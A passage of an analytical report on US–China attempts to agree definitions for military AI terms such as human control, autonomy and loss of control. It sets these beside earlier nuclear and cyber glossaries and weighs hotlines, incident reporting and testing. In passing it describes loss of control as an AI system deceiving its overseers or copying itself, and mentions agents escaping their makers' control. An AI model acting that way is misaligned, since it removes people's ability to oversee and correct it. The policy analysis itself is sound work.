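| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control" (控制) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi, September 2026 | Keep AI under 管控, "management and control" | AI technology as a whole |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "always be involved" | "any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Bessent, same sentence | Don't allow SI to be "autonomous" | "major military actions" |
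| Bessent, later in the interview | Are "involved" | The launch of any "major military operation" |

Bessent's first version has the widest scope but gives humans the weakest role. It would apply to a single drone strike on a truck, but the machine makes the decision and a human is only "involved" in it. Someone who read the recommendation and said nothing might count. The Lima statement gave humans control of the decision, but only for nuclear weapons.

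Bessent's second and third versions apply only to "major" actions, a word he did not define. A missile attack on an airbase is plainly major. A warning shot at a patrol boat or one drone shooting down another probably isn't, but a crisis between the two navies could easily begin with either. Colin Kahl's proposal for human authorization in peacetime encounters would cover those cases.

The last version also covers only the launch. A general who ordered an air campaign would satisfy it, even if software then chose a thousand targets over the following week. The same campaign might break the second version, because the software would be acting autonomously within a major military action. Bessent probably meant all three as the same promise and was speaking loosely on television. It is unclear which version the presidents accepted.

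The opening paragraphs of Xinhua's account of Shenzhen cover the relationship as a whole, and the joint step they report is an agreement to "map out an action plan" for it. Xi had made the point about human control in Washington two months earlier: 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, "humans must keep management and control of AI technology". 人类 can mean individual people or humankind. Chinese officials also use 管控 for keeping risks and disputes in check, so the sentence sounds more like a call for societies to regulate a technology than a rule about who approves a strike. A country could follow it by passing laws on AI companies and still let a weapon choose its own targets.

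BigGo Finance also reported an agreement in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. Nine days after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

### The state of the official dialogue

At their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the two governments discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, according to Sun (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. No second round followed, and Xiao Qian noted in an article that CISS republished in September 2026 that the two countries had gone two years without formal talks on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say they think the Geneva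 meeting stalled partly because of who attended, and they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

After the presidents agreed in May 2026 to try again, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York as an addition to trade talks. China Daily covered the AI discussion in one sentence. The September texts then "established" a dialogue and in the next line set the date of its "next" exchange, so both governments may have counted the New York discussion as the first.

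It is unclear whether the November round took place. Yonhap thought the White House's "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the United States could regard the promise as kept. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "the next round" instead, which sounds more like a session between delegations. Lawder and Chiacu's report on Shenzhen mentions no such session. The incident channel may be further along. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that as far as he knew it was already operating.

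Neither September text puts definitions on the agenda, which is only "risks and benefits". Officials could still discuss definitions under that heading, since they can't report an incident without some idea of what one is. But the two governments want different things from the talks, which could limit how far they go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit texts came out, Guo described the same dialogue as an important path towards AI that benefits the whole world, and called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations as the main channel. An American delegation that followed Kratsios might accept a working definition of "incident" for the two countries' own use but refuse one that China could take to the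 UN.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

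## What earlier glossaries between rival states achieved

Experts from rival states had written glossaries before the AI teams tried, and three have been in print for more than ten years. American and Chinese scientists wrote one on nuclear security, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote one on nuclear terms, and a Russian–American group defined terms for conflict in cyberspace. All three groups finished a joint text, which the AI teams had planned but abandoned.

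| Glossary | Writers | Terms | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese nuclear security glossary, 2008 | Committees of American and Chinese scientists | About 1,000, most of them without definitions | One bilingual book |
| Five-power nuclear glossary, 2015 and 2022 | Experts from the five governments | 60 in the 2022 edition | One text in four languages |
| Russian–American cyber terms, 2011 and 2014 | Unofficial experts | 20, then 20 more | Jointly worded definitions |
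| Military AI lists, 2024 to 2026 | Unofficial American and Chinese experts | 26, then nine, then one | Two separate texts |

### The 2008 nuclear security glossary

The US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years when they decided, in April 2006, to write a glossary. Despite having interpreters and bilingual members, the two sides often understood the same term differently, according to the preface to the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. The Chinese group drafted the first list of terms. The teams then worked mostly by email, met twice in Beijing, had reviewers in both countries check the text, and agreed on the final text in November 2007.

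The American team of five included Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb. Eight of the ten Chinese members came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, or from a Beijing institute that does related theoretical work. Many members had therefore worked on the things they were naming. This is less true of the AI teams, which include many lawyers and international relations scholars.

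Most entries only pair a term with its equivalent, such as "chain reaction" and 链式反应. The National Academies, the academy's parent organisation, had planned to define only about 100 of the 1,000 terms. When a term had several possible equivalents in the other language, the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. They printed every meaning of a term that had several even within one language.

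One example is the entry for "active defense" (积极防御), which has three notes. In the first, the term means China's military strategy, under which China strikes only after an enemy has struck but may then go on the offensive. In the second, it means an American tactic, a limited attack or counterattack to keep the enemy out of a contested position. In the third, it means shooting down missiles. The AI lists don't set the two countries' meanings side by side in this way.

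A joint text can still differ between its languages. As an example of a material that can undergo fission but that slow neutrons can't split, the English column gives uranium-236 and the Chinese column gives uranium-238. Both examples are correct, so the mismatch is harmless, but both teams and their reviewers missed it.

### Terms that resisted agreement in 2008

The term "assassin's mace" (杀手锏) may have caused the most trouble. American analysts use it for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. Ming-Shih Lu, who chaired the American panel, told Physics Today (*US, China settle on nuclear terms*, 2009) that the Chinese at first dismissed it as American jargon. They agreed to include it after learning that former president Jiang Zemin had once used it in a speech. The agreed entry describes a metal weapon that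 fighters in classical novels throw unexpectedly, and a metaphor for a special skill kept for a critical moment. It doesn't mention Taiwan or any strategy, so it doesn't explain why Americans worry about the phrase.

"Deterrence" (威慑) looks like a success. The teams agreed on one definition, the prevention of an action "by fear of the consequences", in wording that matches the Pentagon's military dictionary. "Compellence", the use of threats to make an opponent do something, has its own entry and Chinese word, 威逼. According to a note, compellence is meant to stop an action already under way, while deterrence is meant to prevent a future one.

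Chinese military writers have often used 威慑 for both deterrence and compellence. 威逼, a word for compellence, suggests bullying in everyday Chinese, so officials would be unlikely to use it for their own policy. In a May 2016 talk in Washington, reported in The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), the Tsinghua nuclear policy scholar Li Bin still listed deterrence and compellence among the ideas on which the two countries' thinking diverged. Li argued that because large conflicts grow out of small ones, it may be impossible in practice to tell deterrence from compellence. If one army has crossed a border and the other side threatens to use nuclear weapons, the threat may well be meant both to halt the invasion, which is compellence, and to prevent a wider war, which is deterrence.

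Li objected to the distinction, not the translation, so the glossary had not failed at its purpose. But the disagreement shows that two sides can share a definition of deterrence for eight years and still disagree about what counts as an example of it.

The teams gave Chinese equivalents but no definitions for other contested ideas, including "arms race stability", "crisis stability" and "disarmament". That was probably sensible for a dictionary, but it means that the size of the book is a poor guide to how much the teams agreed.

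### Who used the 2008 glossary

The Academy released the glossary in Washington on 20 November 2008, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008). The Chinese publisher's first printing was 2,000 copies. Raymond Jeanloz, a member of the American team, called the process "enormously useful" and said the discussions had given the Americans a richer sense of the ambiguities of translation. His account is believable, but it describes what the writers learned, and there seems to be little public evidence about readers.

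The National Academies promised to review the glossary's impact after a year. Their project page says that reviews took place and that the teams added a small number of terms, but it reports no findings. It also says the joint effort "led to" the five-power glossary. The timing and China's role make this plausible. The five governments agreed to write their glossary less than a year after the Academy released the book, and China, which had just worked on the first glossary, led work on the second. But *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study of the five powers' talks, cites an official from one of the five who traced the idea to American and Soviet treaty negotiations. Both accounts may be partly right, and both come from people with a stake in the question.

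### The five-power nuclear glossary

At a conference in London in 2009, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain agreed to produce a glossary. According to BASIC (2018), a nuclear policy think tank, China led this work, while Britain led on verifying disarmament and France on a common way of reporting. A working group started in 2011, and in a diplomatic note of 4 May 2015, China's UN mission submitted the first edition on behalf of all five to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

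Hoell and Persbo of the European Leadership Network, who with colleagues interviewed more than 60 officials and experts, found that the glossary disappointed some states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states took many definitions from existing glossaries, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and left out disarmament terms. One critic said the work was "adding insult to injury" while the five were questioning whether their older disarmament promises still applied.

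Officials replied that this was "nuts and bolts" work without which disarmament couldn't function, and that by adopting earlier definitions the five had reaffirmed them. The second point is fair, because a definition that Washington and Moscow had used between themselves carried more weight once Beijing accepted it too. But it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, that the governments were writing definitions instead of reducing weapons.

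A second edition followed, although relations among the five, whom diplomats call the P5, got worse. They held no formal conferences in 2017 or 2018. In January 2019 they restarted the glossary work, and the group met four times in about a year. China wanted a long document to show progress, while officials from other countries doubted that there was time for one. In February 2020 the five announced that they had finished, subject to approval in their capitals, but the foreword to the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) dates its completion to 2021. The P5 (2021) submitted the glossary to the next review conference in a working paper dated 31 December 2021, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

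The new edition has a chapter on verification, monitoring and inspection, and defines nuclear warhead dismantlement, possibly as a partial answer to the critics. It has only three entries on strategic policy. One defines "nuclear declaratory policy" as policy on nuclear forces that a state announces in public statements and documents. The definition covers both China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and another country's refusal to make that promise. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status and commits nobody to any position.

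Even the foreword varies between languages. The English, French and Russian versions describe the glossary as containing 60 *new* terms, while the Chinese version gives 60 as the total number of entries (共60个词条). Both are correct if the 2022 book contains only additions to the first edition. Its weapons section suggests this, since it opens with "detonator" and "nuclear weapon" is not among its first few entries.

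The five did settle one translation that the AI teams have not. Their Chinese text uses 核安全 for "nuclear safety" and 核安保 for "nuclear security", the same split between 安全 and 安保 that Zhao Xingyu has proposed for computing. The 2008 glossary had used 核安全 for "nuclear security" in its Chinese title, which under the later terms would mean "nuclear safety". Russian has the same difficulty because безопасность means both safety and security, so the Russian text adds an adjective and calls nuclear security "physical nuclear" безопасность. Four languages now have matching terms that distinguish preventing a reactor accident from preventing a theft of plutonium, which is one of the clearest achievements in the book.

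### What the five powers left to other meetings

In a 2016 talk, a year after the first edition, Li Bin said that it lacked general concepts, including deterrence, compellence, "arms race" and the difference between a "threat" and a "security challenge". According to Li, Americans see a threat where another state has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while Chinese officials see a security challenge in any potentially dangerous situation, whatever anyone intends. American planners could therefore say that a nuclear warhead for destroying bunkers was no threat to China, because they had sized the programme for North Korea. Even with every word translated correctly, Chinese planners would still object that such a weapon made nuclear use more likely.

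Even so, Li supported the glossary as a necessary step, as did Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official. Li called the existing US–Chinese nuclear dialogues "difficult and inefficient", partly because the two countries think about nuclear weapons differently.

The five governments discussed such differences in a separate working group on nuclear doctrine. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that these discussions had "immense value" because a government could ask another directly what its policy meant. China's build-up is an obvious subject for such questions. Chinese officials told the interviewers that China was modernising its forces so that they could survive a first strike and retaliate. American officials had written in 2018 that China's secrecy about the programme raised questions about its intentions. An agreed definition of "nuclear forces"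 wouldn't have clarified either statement. In 2020 the five decided to make the doctrine discussion permanent.

Few uses of the five-power glossary are documented. There seems to be no public case of negotiators using it to settle a dispute, though diplomats might not record such a thing. Its clearest influence has been on the AI talks, since Xiao Qian cited it as evidence that rivals could agree on sensitive terms. If the National Academies are right about the 2008 book, both nuclear glossaries are best known for encouraging later glossaries.

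### Russian and American cyber definitions

Gady and Austin wrote in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy* that Russia and the United States had been unable to establish a common understanding on most aspects of cybersecurity. Their publisher, the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, worked with the Information Security Institute at Moscow State University to try to fill that gap. On 27 April 2011 the two institutes published 20 agreed definitions. They defined cyberspace, for example, as "an electronic medium" for information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011).

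Like the AI talks, the project was a Track II effort. The experts began with words containing "cyber", such as "cyber infrastructure" and "cyber attack". According to the EastWest Institute, they worked on later terms at an off-the-record meeting in Brussels, aiming to reach 40. *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014) added 20 more terms. In its notice of the second report, *Critical Terminology Foundations 2*, the institute gives 40 as the number of terms in the first, but that is probably the total for both.

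The two delegations agreed on a single text for each definition, so a reader can't see what either side gave up. The AI teams chose not to follow this method. Using the word "cyber" was a Russian concession, because Russian officials usually speak of "information security", which can include what people publish as well as the machines that carry it. Russian experts could accept a definition of "cyber attack" and still consider hostile propaganda part of the problem.

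Karl Rauscher, who led the project for the EastWest Institute, claimed in *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* that Russians and Americans had never before "really agreed on the terms" that rules for cyber conflict would need. He was describing his own organization's work, and there seems to be no record of either government adopting the definitions. Later evidence suggests that the definitions didn't settle the matter even among specialists. Russia Matters, a Harvard project that began some years after the first report, published a paper in which Russian and American authors agreed that a binding cyber agreement was out of reach for now and that cyber terms still needed clarifying "as much as possible".

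### The NATO–Russia glossary

NATO and Russia produced a broader glossary of contemporary political and military terms. It covers international law, military strategy, tactics, and humanitarian and peacekeeping activities, and was intended for senior bodies on both sides as well as diplomats, soldiers, scholars, journalists and translators. This list of intended users doesn't show that any of them used it.

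NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The suspension ended most of the joint work in which officers might have needed the glossary. It would be unfair to count the breakdown as a failure of the glossary, because it had nothing to do with vocabulary and nobody designed the glossary to prevent a war. But work on the glossary lost its purpose when the meetings stopped. There is little public record of a separate NATO–Russia glossary of nuclear terms, and it is hard to establish whether anyone maintained it.

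### How stable the defined things were

The nuclear teams had the advantage that a detonator, a missile silo or a gram of uranium-235 is the same thing in Beijing as in Washington, and was much the same in 2022 as in 2008. Both nuclear glossaries could also borrow from the IAEA, which had spent decades defining materials and procedures for its inspectors. The five powers seem mainly to have added terms between the two editions of their glossary.

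Policy language became outdated faster even there. The 2008 index lists both an "old nuclear triad" and a "new triad", the latter a phrase from the George W. Bush administration's nuclear planning. The entry on dissuasion describes "current U.S. thinking". An American computing programme for simulating weapons changed its name before the book appeared, so the teams had to add a note.

The cyber experts faced machines and methods that changed much more quickly. They kept at least some definitions from becoming outdated by making them very general. For example, "electronic medium" will cover almost any future network. But such general definitions don't help much with hard cases, such as whether spying on a power grid's computers is an attack.

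The military AI lists contain both sorts of term. "Neural network" and "machine learning" are like the nuclear hardware terms because international standards already define them, and the two lists mostly agree on them. The terms that matter more for policy have changed within two years. The Pentagon is revising the directive behind the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and the White House has renamed AI itself. Neither list has an entry for an AI agent, though both governments have since taken up the issue of agents that escape their makers' control.

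The 2008 teams expected some of this trouble. They published the book with a web version that showed each change next to the original wording, and they meant to update it routinely. Their subject hardly needed such a record of changes. It would suit the AI lists much better, because a Chinese official reading the American definition of an autonomous weapon in 2027 will need to know which version of the directive it came from.

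## Whether common definitions help without common policy

There is little evidence that earlier glossaries between rival states were used, so the case for the military AI lists rests mostly on argument. That argument assumes that some dangerous misunderstandings come from words, that written definitions reduce them, that the benefit passes from the experts to the officials and officers who would act in a crisis, and that the two governments can benefit without agreeing on what armed forces may do with AI. If any of these assumptions is false, the lists may still interest scholars but would do little to make a crisis safer.

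### A message about a drone

Suppose a Chinese surveillance drone flies straight at an American destroyer in the South China Sea. A Chinese officer sends the message "该无人机自主行动，已失控" over a crisis line, and an interpreter translates it as "The drone acted autonomously and is out of control." The American officer who receives it has a few minutes to advise the ship's captain.

An officer who has never seen the Chinese list might first think of an autonomous weapon, which US policy defines as one that selects its own targets. The officer might then take "out of control" to mean that the drone has chosen the destroyer and nobody can recall it, which would give the captain good reason to shoot it down. A more suspicious officer might take the same sentence as an excuse, because a government that wanted to test the ship's defences would also blame the machine.

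The Chinese list from CISS defines autonomous control as pursuing a goal that people set beforehand, and the definition doesn't mention weapons. Li Qiang's paper gives 失控 ("out of control") two meanings: the system isn't running as people intended, or people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Knowing both texts, the officer would understand roughly that "we gave the drone a task, and either it has strayed from the task or we can't steer it any more." The captain still needs to know which, but the officer can now ask, "Can your operators turn it round?", a question that wouldn't occur to an officer who assumed that nobody could recall the drone.

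The risk is different if the Americans tell the Chinese navy that they have lost control of an autonomous drone. A Chinese officer who relies on everyday Chinese might picture something like a skidding car and wait for the Americans to fix it. In the American glossary, loss of control means that people can't direct or oversee the system, possibly because it deceives them or copies itself. If the Americans meant that, the Chinese navy should also worry about other drones that run the same software. The American definition of autonomy also covers systems with minimal supervision, so the officer could ask who was watching the drone, whereas the Chinese definition suggests that nobody was.

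The American list could also mislead this reader. It has no entry for "out of control" alone, so a Chinese officer who searched for the phrase would find "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can mean a technological chain reaction that governments can't stop. An American who used the phrase to report a failed radio link would have sent a much more frightening message than intended.

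Both lists help only if the sender uses words as the experts do. On 11 March 2026, China's defence ministry published a bilingual statement on military AI with 失控 in its Chinese title. The English title has "technological runaway", but the CISS paper on 失控, dated 28 December 2025, translates the word as "Loss of control". An American who looked up "runaway" would not find it in either list.

A plainer message would need no glossary. The Chinese officer could write that the drone has no weapons, that its software chose the course, that operators lost the radio link at 14:02 and can't turn it back, and that it has fuel for forty minutes. Qi Haotian's proposed template for quick factual reports follows the same principle. Such a template is probably the best alternative to the lists because it lets officers avoid the difficult words. The lists would still help whoever drafts the template by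 showing that 自主 (autonomous) and 失控 (out of control) shouldn't be on it.

A form could also replace "out of control" with a scale. Apollo Research found that even specialists' definitions of the term vary widely in scope. It proposed three grades based on severity and persistence: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A drone that strayed for ten minutes and came back would presumably count as a deviation.

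### Words, interests and mistrust

There seems to be no public record of a US–Chinese military crisis that began with a misunderstood AI term. The evidence that terminology causes trouble comes from meetings, where Colin Kahl and Jack Shanahan both saw experts struggle with it. A sceptic could argue that the two governments disagree mainly because they want different things. In March, the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, asked about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, criticised unrestricted militarisation of AI and its use as a tool for violating other countries' sovereignty. American officials could reject that criticism without misunderstanding any of its terms.

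In the exchange that began with Sisson, Xiao Qian describes the AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each country makes the other less secure by trying to protect itself. Xiao sees uncertainty about the other side's intentions as the root cause. Neither country can learn from a shared definition of "autonomous weapon" whether the other plans to use one in the Taiwan Strait.

But mistrust also makes unclear words more dangerous. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting observes that where trust is low, people read anything unclear in the worst way by default. Dong was writing about fake videos, but the observation also fits the drone message. An ally who read "out of control" would probably phone to clarify, while a rival could take the phrase as a threat. Clearer wording could therefore help even though the rivalry causes most of the danger.

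A UN webinar on 7 May 2026 offers some evidence that differences in vocabulary can arise without rivalry. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) reports that the session drew more than 160 people and dealt with misunderstandings between technical and policy specialists. The panellists found that these groups use the same word for different things, use different words for the same thing, and weigh trade-offs differently. Their examples included trust, reliability, autonomy and meaningful human control.

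Misunderstanding the term "accuracy" could matter in war. In AI research, accuracy is the percentage of a model's predictions on a test set that are correct. An official who hears that a target-recognition program is 95% accurate may expect it to be right 95 times out of 100 in the field. But if the test pictures showed tanks in a desert, the figure is a poor guide to how well the program recognises tanks in snow. The panellists feared that such misunderstandings lead people to trust AI too much and then to allow less time for human decisions, including those about targets.

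Engineers and diplomats in the same country aren't strategic rivals, so some of their misunderstandings are about words. Two lists arranged by nationality won't reveal these important gaps within each country. Neither list defines accuracy, but the Chinese list's entry on predictability requires a system's outputs to be accurate, reliable and repeatable, which ties predictability closely to accuracy. One panellist warned against treating accuracy and predictability as interchangeable, because a score on a test set doesn't show how a weapon will behave across all the circumstances its users expect.

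### What a written definition can fix

Diplomats often want a word to stay vague. Some panellists at the webinar argued that technical disciplines narrow a term to one interpretation so that they can measure it, while law, doctrine and diplomacy may deliberately leave room for interpretation. Multilateral talks can therefore produce a text that nearly everyone accepts, even though states still disagree about what it requires. If Biden and Xi had needed to define "human control" before their 2024 statement in Lima, they would have had to settle whether a nuclear missile may choose its own target after launch, and they might not have issued a statement.

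Two parallel lists avoid much of this problem, because neither government has to sign the other's definition. The presidents can keep their vague sentence while officials on each side know how the other is likely to read it. Opponents of an agreement can still quote the lists to argue that the other country never meant what it signed.

Definitions also become outdated. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes itself as "a living document", and its entry on autonomous weapons quotes a directive that the Pentagon has orders to revise. An outdated definition is probably better than none for a scholar, who has time to check it, but it could be worse than none for an officer in a hurry, who might rely on it instead of asking what the word means.

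Nobody seems to have tested whether the lists help their readers, though a test would be fairly easy because the unofficial talks already use fictional crises. Organisers could send the drone message to several groups of retired officers, give the lists to half of the groups, and compare how many decide to fire. The result would probably be more useful to the two governments than ten more entries.

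### From the experts to the officers on duty

In September 2026, experts from the dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne. Nobody will consult a footnoted glossary in that time, so the definitions would have to reach officers and interpreters earlier, through training or the design of the message form.

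Findings from Track II talks often don't reach policy. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of a 2021 report on cyber threats to nuclear command systems by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. American and Chinese participants called for attention to the risk, but Jiang writes that their points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". Jiang has taken part in several such dialogues, so this is an insider's judgment.

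Other participants are more positive. In the June collection, Qi credits the Track II talks with "tangible policy impact", but gives no example, and wants their findings to break through bureaucratic barriers next. The participants do have ways to influence policy, since CISS carries out research for China's foreign ministry, among others, and Kahl used to run the Pentagon's policy office.

The principle of human control over nuclear weapons is the most likely to have had an influence on policy. The experts reported agreeing on it seven months before the Lima statement, but that doesn't prove their influence, since the Pentagon had already made a similar promise about its own forces. An official can also repeat the principle after one briefing, but 36 entries are much harder to pass on. The defence ministry's use of "technological runaway" suggests that its translators either hadn't seen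 the CISS paper or didn't feel bound by it.

Some of the officers who might need the definitions already meet. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) carries a Chinese defence ministry statement on the fourth meeting of the two militaries' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The group discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but the statement doesn't mention AI. A card with ten terms would probably suit these officers better than either list.

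The webinar's panellists wanted technical experts to take part in policy discussions from the start. For the AI incident channel, this could mean including one author of each list when officials draft the reporting form.

### When a definition is already a policy

A definition determines what a rule covers, so two governments that agree on one have already made a policy choice. For example, Jiang proposes that the two countries explore a ban on "unmanned platforms" that carry nuclear weapons, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Taken literally, the Chinese list's definition of an unmanned combat platform covers every nuclear missile, since a missile is a weapon system with nobody on board. The American list excludes missiles from unmanned systems but not from unmanned platforms.

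Jiang clearly doesn't mean to abolish missiles, and later in the same proposal the term changes to "autonomous delivery vehicles". But someone would still have to define whether the ban covers a cruise missile that can circle for an hour and accept a new target, and that definition would determine which weapons each country gives up.

Kahl's reply to Sisson raises a similar problem. Kahl suggests mutual definitions of dangerous military actions that involve AI, including "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function". Suppose American operators enter a Chinese military network to study an AI system, and the system crashes. The United States might not want to count this as a dangerous action, but China would have good reason to, because Chinese strategists worry that American cyber operations could be preparing for wider attacks. The two sides couldn't agree on the definition without settling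 part of their dispute over such operations.

The objection applies to joint definitions, though, and the two teams chose not to write any. A government concedes nothing when experts describe two meanings side by side. Brookings says the lists are meant to provide "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings", and China Daily reported that Dong told the January 2025 webinar that comparing definitions could "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The lists would be useful even before either government had decided anything, because negotiators who had both would see from the start that a ban on nuclear-armed unmanned platforms needs to address missiles.

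This defence is convincing for talks, where people have time to compare meanings, but an incident channel also needs a rule about what to report. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", which would postpone the choice of that rule. The two sides would start by sharing limited information about incidents that worry them, including incidents already in the news, rather than immediately negotiating what each must disclose. A working definition of "incident" could then develop from these cases.

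A government could also exploit a known difference in definitions. It might propose a promise of meaningful human control because it knows that its own weapons meet its own definition. Publishing the definitions gives some protection, because the other government can read them and object.

### Definitions, hotlines and testing in recent proposals

Proposals for confidence-building between the two countries differ widely in the role they give terminology. The table compares five. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes regular US–Chinese military talks on maritime safety as its model. Another row covers three American experts at a Brookings event in October 2026.

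| Proposal | Place of definitions | Place of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl, eight ideas, November 2025 | First and second: types of failure and incident, then dangerous actions | Testing principles third, notice of exercises fourth, communication procedures fifth |
| Godek and Elmgren, four functions of a standing dialogue | First: shared definitions and categories of risk and incident | Routine information sharing second |
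| Jiang, eight recommendations | Within the first: exchanges on what "human control" means | Crisis procedures and hotlines fourth, testing sixth |
| Qi, June 2026 | None | Regular channels and hotlines first, limited sharing of testing practices perhaps later |
| Experts at Brookings, October 2026 | None reported | Incident communication, technical exchanges and safety testing |

Definitions may come near the top of Kahl's list because a new body has to sort reports into categories before it can compare them, not necessarily because he thinks they matter most. He calls the ideas "possible avenues". The Brookings experts who considered what the next official talks could achieve concentrated on other things. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted a structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible.

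Kahl, and Godek and Elmgren, also want definitions that sort problems into categories, which the lists mostly lack. Sisson divides technical failures into errors that engineers can identify, errors that they can't, and signals distorted by nature. An officer filling in a form could choose one of these more easily than decide whether a drone was autonomous. Officials could also borrow existing categories. An article from Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the renewed dialogue around the three in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

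Shared terms are probably most useful for testing. Kahl wants the two militaries to exchange their testing principles and documents, but not code. In the American list, the Pentagon tests whether a system is reliable within "explicit, well-defined uses". In the Chinese list, a reliable system must work consistently under various conditions, resist malicious attacks to some degree and have a fallback for serious failures. A program that recognises tanks only in deserts could be reliable in the American sense if commanders used it only there, whereas a Chinese tester might also check whether it works in snow and resists hacking. Without both definitions, a Chinese reader could think "reliable" in an American test report promised much more than it did.

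Hotlines can work with far less shared vocabulary. In the June collection, Dong recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis a message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 and used it in the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. It settled no basic dispute, but Dong credits it with giving leaders a few hours before any irreversible action. Dong wants a similar arrangement for AI-generated fakes, so that Washington and Beijing can consult before they respond politically.

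Rules of behaviour are another alternative. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that most militaries have little experience with uncrewed systems and so face new risks of accident and miscalculation. It adds that even adversaries agreed on rules for managing their encounters during earlier periods of tension and military innovation. A rule that drones must stay a certain distance from the other navy's ships would have prevented the problem in the South China Sea, provided the drone worked, without either side having to define autonomy.

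Sun Chenghao argued in reply to Sisson that even the most sophisticated taxonomies won't ensure stability without political trust and legal norms. Sun would add "red lines" around forbidden military uses of AI, advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

### A glossary in place of restraint

Governments might also find it convenient to discuss words instead of limiting weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September to be confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development and can't be enforced or verified. A glossary requires even less of a government than an incident channel does.

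Modest measures such as shared definitions have political appeal. An article in Lawfare links the return of confidence-building measures to the difficulty of making or keeping treaties and bans. In the United States, these measures also don't need approval from Congress. Critics of the five nuclear powers' glossary had a similar complaint.

But a glossary can only displace restraint that governments would otherwise have accepted, and there is little sign that they would have accepted any here. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and is now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the October event that arms control wasn't a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. At the UN weapons talks in November, Russia's delegation objected to the word "negotiate". No government seems to have cited the AI lists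 as a reason for delay, though the lists may be too little known to serve as an excuse.

Agreed limits on weapons also need shared definitions at some point. If the two countries followed Sun's advice and drew a red line around "fully autonomous" weapons, the phrase would cover far fewer weapons as China's 2022 working paper uses it than as Americans usually do. China could then field a weapon that Americans believed it had renounced.

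Several panellists at the UN webinar thought that most discussions of military AI overestimate what it can do and treat its adoption as inevitable, which leaves little room to conclude that it doesn't suit a particular task. The two lists are open to this criticism, since an entry on how people should control an AI weapon presupposes that there will be one. The panellists wanted states to decide first whether AI is fit for a task and to keep the option of not using it. Some also called for slower purchasing, because a "fabricated urgency" was leading militaries to cut short their testing. They argued that an AI system that can't meet existing safety standards is unsuitable for the job, and that the military shouldn't lower the standards. Either government could adopt that rule on its own, without shared terminology.
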